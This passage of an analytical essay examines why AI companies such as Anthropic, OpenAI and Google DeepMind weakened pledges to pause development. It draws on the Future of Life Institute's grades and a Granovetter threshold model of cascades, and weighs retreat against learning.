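"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of extremely capable systems. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four received lower grades and only Meta received a higher one. The reviewers called the changes to the pause pledges "moving goalposts" and said they had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic to reverse the changes in version 3.0 and Google DeepMind to stop backsliding.

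Anthropic kept its grade and the highest mark for safety frameworks after dropping the general pledge. A company can evidently abandon its most important promise and still rank first if its rivals promise less. This limits how much the Index can pressure companies, because those most worried about their reputation are already near the top.

The four companies that did not answer the institute's survey also received the four lowest grades. Companies may therefore have earned higher grades partly by supplying information, though Z.ai answered and scored only a hundredth of a point above Alibaba, which did not. Careless companies may also be the least likely to answer.

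The institute has taken a side in the debate over AI safety. In March 2023 it organised an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months, and several of its reviewers have publicly warned of catastrophe, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. Such a panel will probably grade severely and give a lot of weight to a dropped pledge to pause. But anyone can check the change in Anthropic's wording against the published versions without relying on the grades.

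Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers decide how to adapt a model and which controls to add. It also objected to a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The first complaint is partly fair for indicators about controls on a finished product, because a developer cannot run those controls on a copy it has given away. It is weaker for safety frameworks, because an open-weight developer can say before release which dangerous abilities it tests for, and Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a framework.

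### Did one retreat cause the next?

Four companies weakened the same promise in less than two years, and each may have acted because others already had. In "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978), the American sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how behaviour can spread this way. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a crowd that might riot.

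Suppose that six companies have all made a pause pledge, and that each will drop it once a certain number of the others have.

| Company | Threshold in group 1 | Drops the pledge? | Threshold in group 2 | Drops the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | Yes | 2 | No |
| C | 2 | Yes | 2 | No |
| D | 3 | Yes | 3 | No |
| E | 4 | Yes | 4 | No |
| F | 5 | Yes | 5 | No |

In two hypothetical groups of six companies, each company drops its pledge once a certain number of others in its group have. In group 1, company A leaves without waiting for anyone, B leaves after one departure, C after two, and so on until no pledges remain. Group 2 is the same except that B waits for two departures. A still leaves, but no other company will leave after only one departure, so the other five pledges survive. Because the companies in the two groups are almost equally committed, it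 would be wrong to conclude from the collapse in group 1 that none of its companies had cared.

The five surviving pledges are also fragile. If any one of those companies dropped its pledge for its own reasons, such as a new chief executive, two companies would have left in total. The companies with a threshold of 2 would then leave, and the rest would follow.

A competitor clause puts a threshold in writing. Under OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's 2025 footnote, the conduct of one rival is enough to meet it, even if that rival never made a pledge. In Granovetter's terms, companies that never joined the norm therefore count among those that have already dropped it.

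The sequence fits a cascade poorly. In a cascade, each company moves because others already have. Google and OpenAI added their conditions within about ten weeks of each other in early 2025, and Anthropic had its footnote by the end of March. Companies that change so close together are often responding to the same events. That January, President Trump revoked the federal order on AI safety testing, and DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. Both events made restraint look like a greater competitive disadvantage to every company.

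Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 also point to shared pressures. Anthropic (2026) blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, the difficulty of proving that a model is dangerous, and safeguards too demanding for one company to build alone. It did not say that a rival had dropped a pledge. The other companies did not quickly follow it, and six months later OpenAI was still applying a framework that promised to halt development at its Critical level.

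Imitation could still have played some part. Companies borrow from one another's frameworks, and OpenAI states in its own that some of its reporting parallels Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria. Anthropic says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and a weaker policy could spread in the same way. Companies may also respond to what they expect rivals to do, as Anthropic did when it prepared for a situation that had not arisen. Timing alone cannot reveal a cascade driven by such expectations. OpenAI's rewritten framework will provide evidence, because a company that had just shown it could sustain a pause would have less reason to drop the promise unless its rivals' retreat had influenced it.

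### Retreat or learning?

Companies wrote the first frameworks before anyone knew how to test for most of the dangers, so some revision was inevitable, and some of it made the frameworks better. Anthropic's 2023 policy specified details such as how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities. A year later, the company replaced several of these details with more general requirements because the right methods kept changing. A company that stuck to outdated tests would keep its commitments but learn less about its models.

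Anthropic also says that version 3.0 reflects what it learned about thresholds and safeguards. It had expected thresholds to give clear answers, but its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. The results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. The company found the safeguards for its third safety level affordable, but it doubts that this will hold at higher levels. It cites a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

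Ambiguous tests are a reason to write clearer thresholds, or to act cautiously when the result is unclear, as Anthropic says it did, but they are not a reason to drop the pause. The case for dropping it depends more on the argument about rivals, and Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had rivals. It did learn that governments were slower to act than it had hoped, which makes a long pause by one company less likely to lead to a joint one. Anthropic therefore seems to have ended the pledge partly because of what it learned, but mostly because it would no longer accept a disadvantage it had once accepted.

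Timing can also help show whether a company revised a rule because it learned something or because the rule had become inconvenient. A company has less to gain from a revision made long before any model is near the limit. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Later that month it applied the standard to a model for the first time. It explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. This reasoning is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made the change a year earlier.

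It also matters whether a revision adds obligations. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some cases, to let outside experts review it. These duties make the company easier to monitor, but they don't replace a promise to stop, since a report can describe a serious danger without obliging anyone to act on it.

A company can rewrite its own pledge without the consent of anyone who relied on it. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and California now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their frameworks, but neither procedure lets an outsider block a change. Members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, revised their rules jointly and mostly tightened them.
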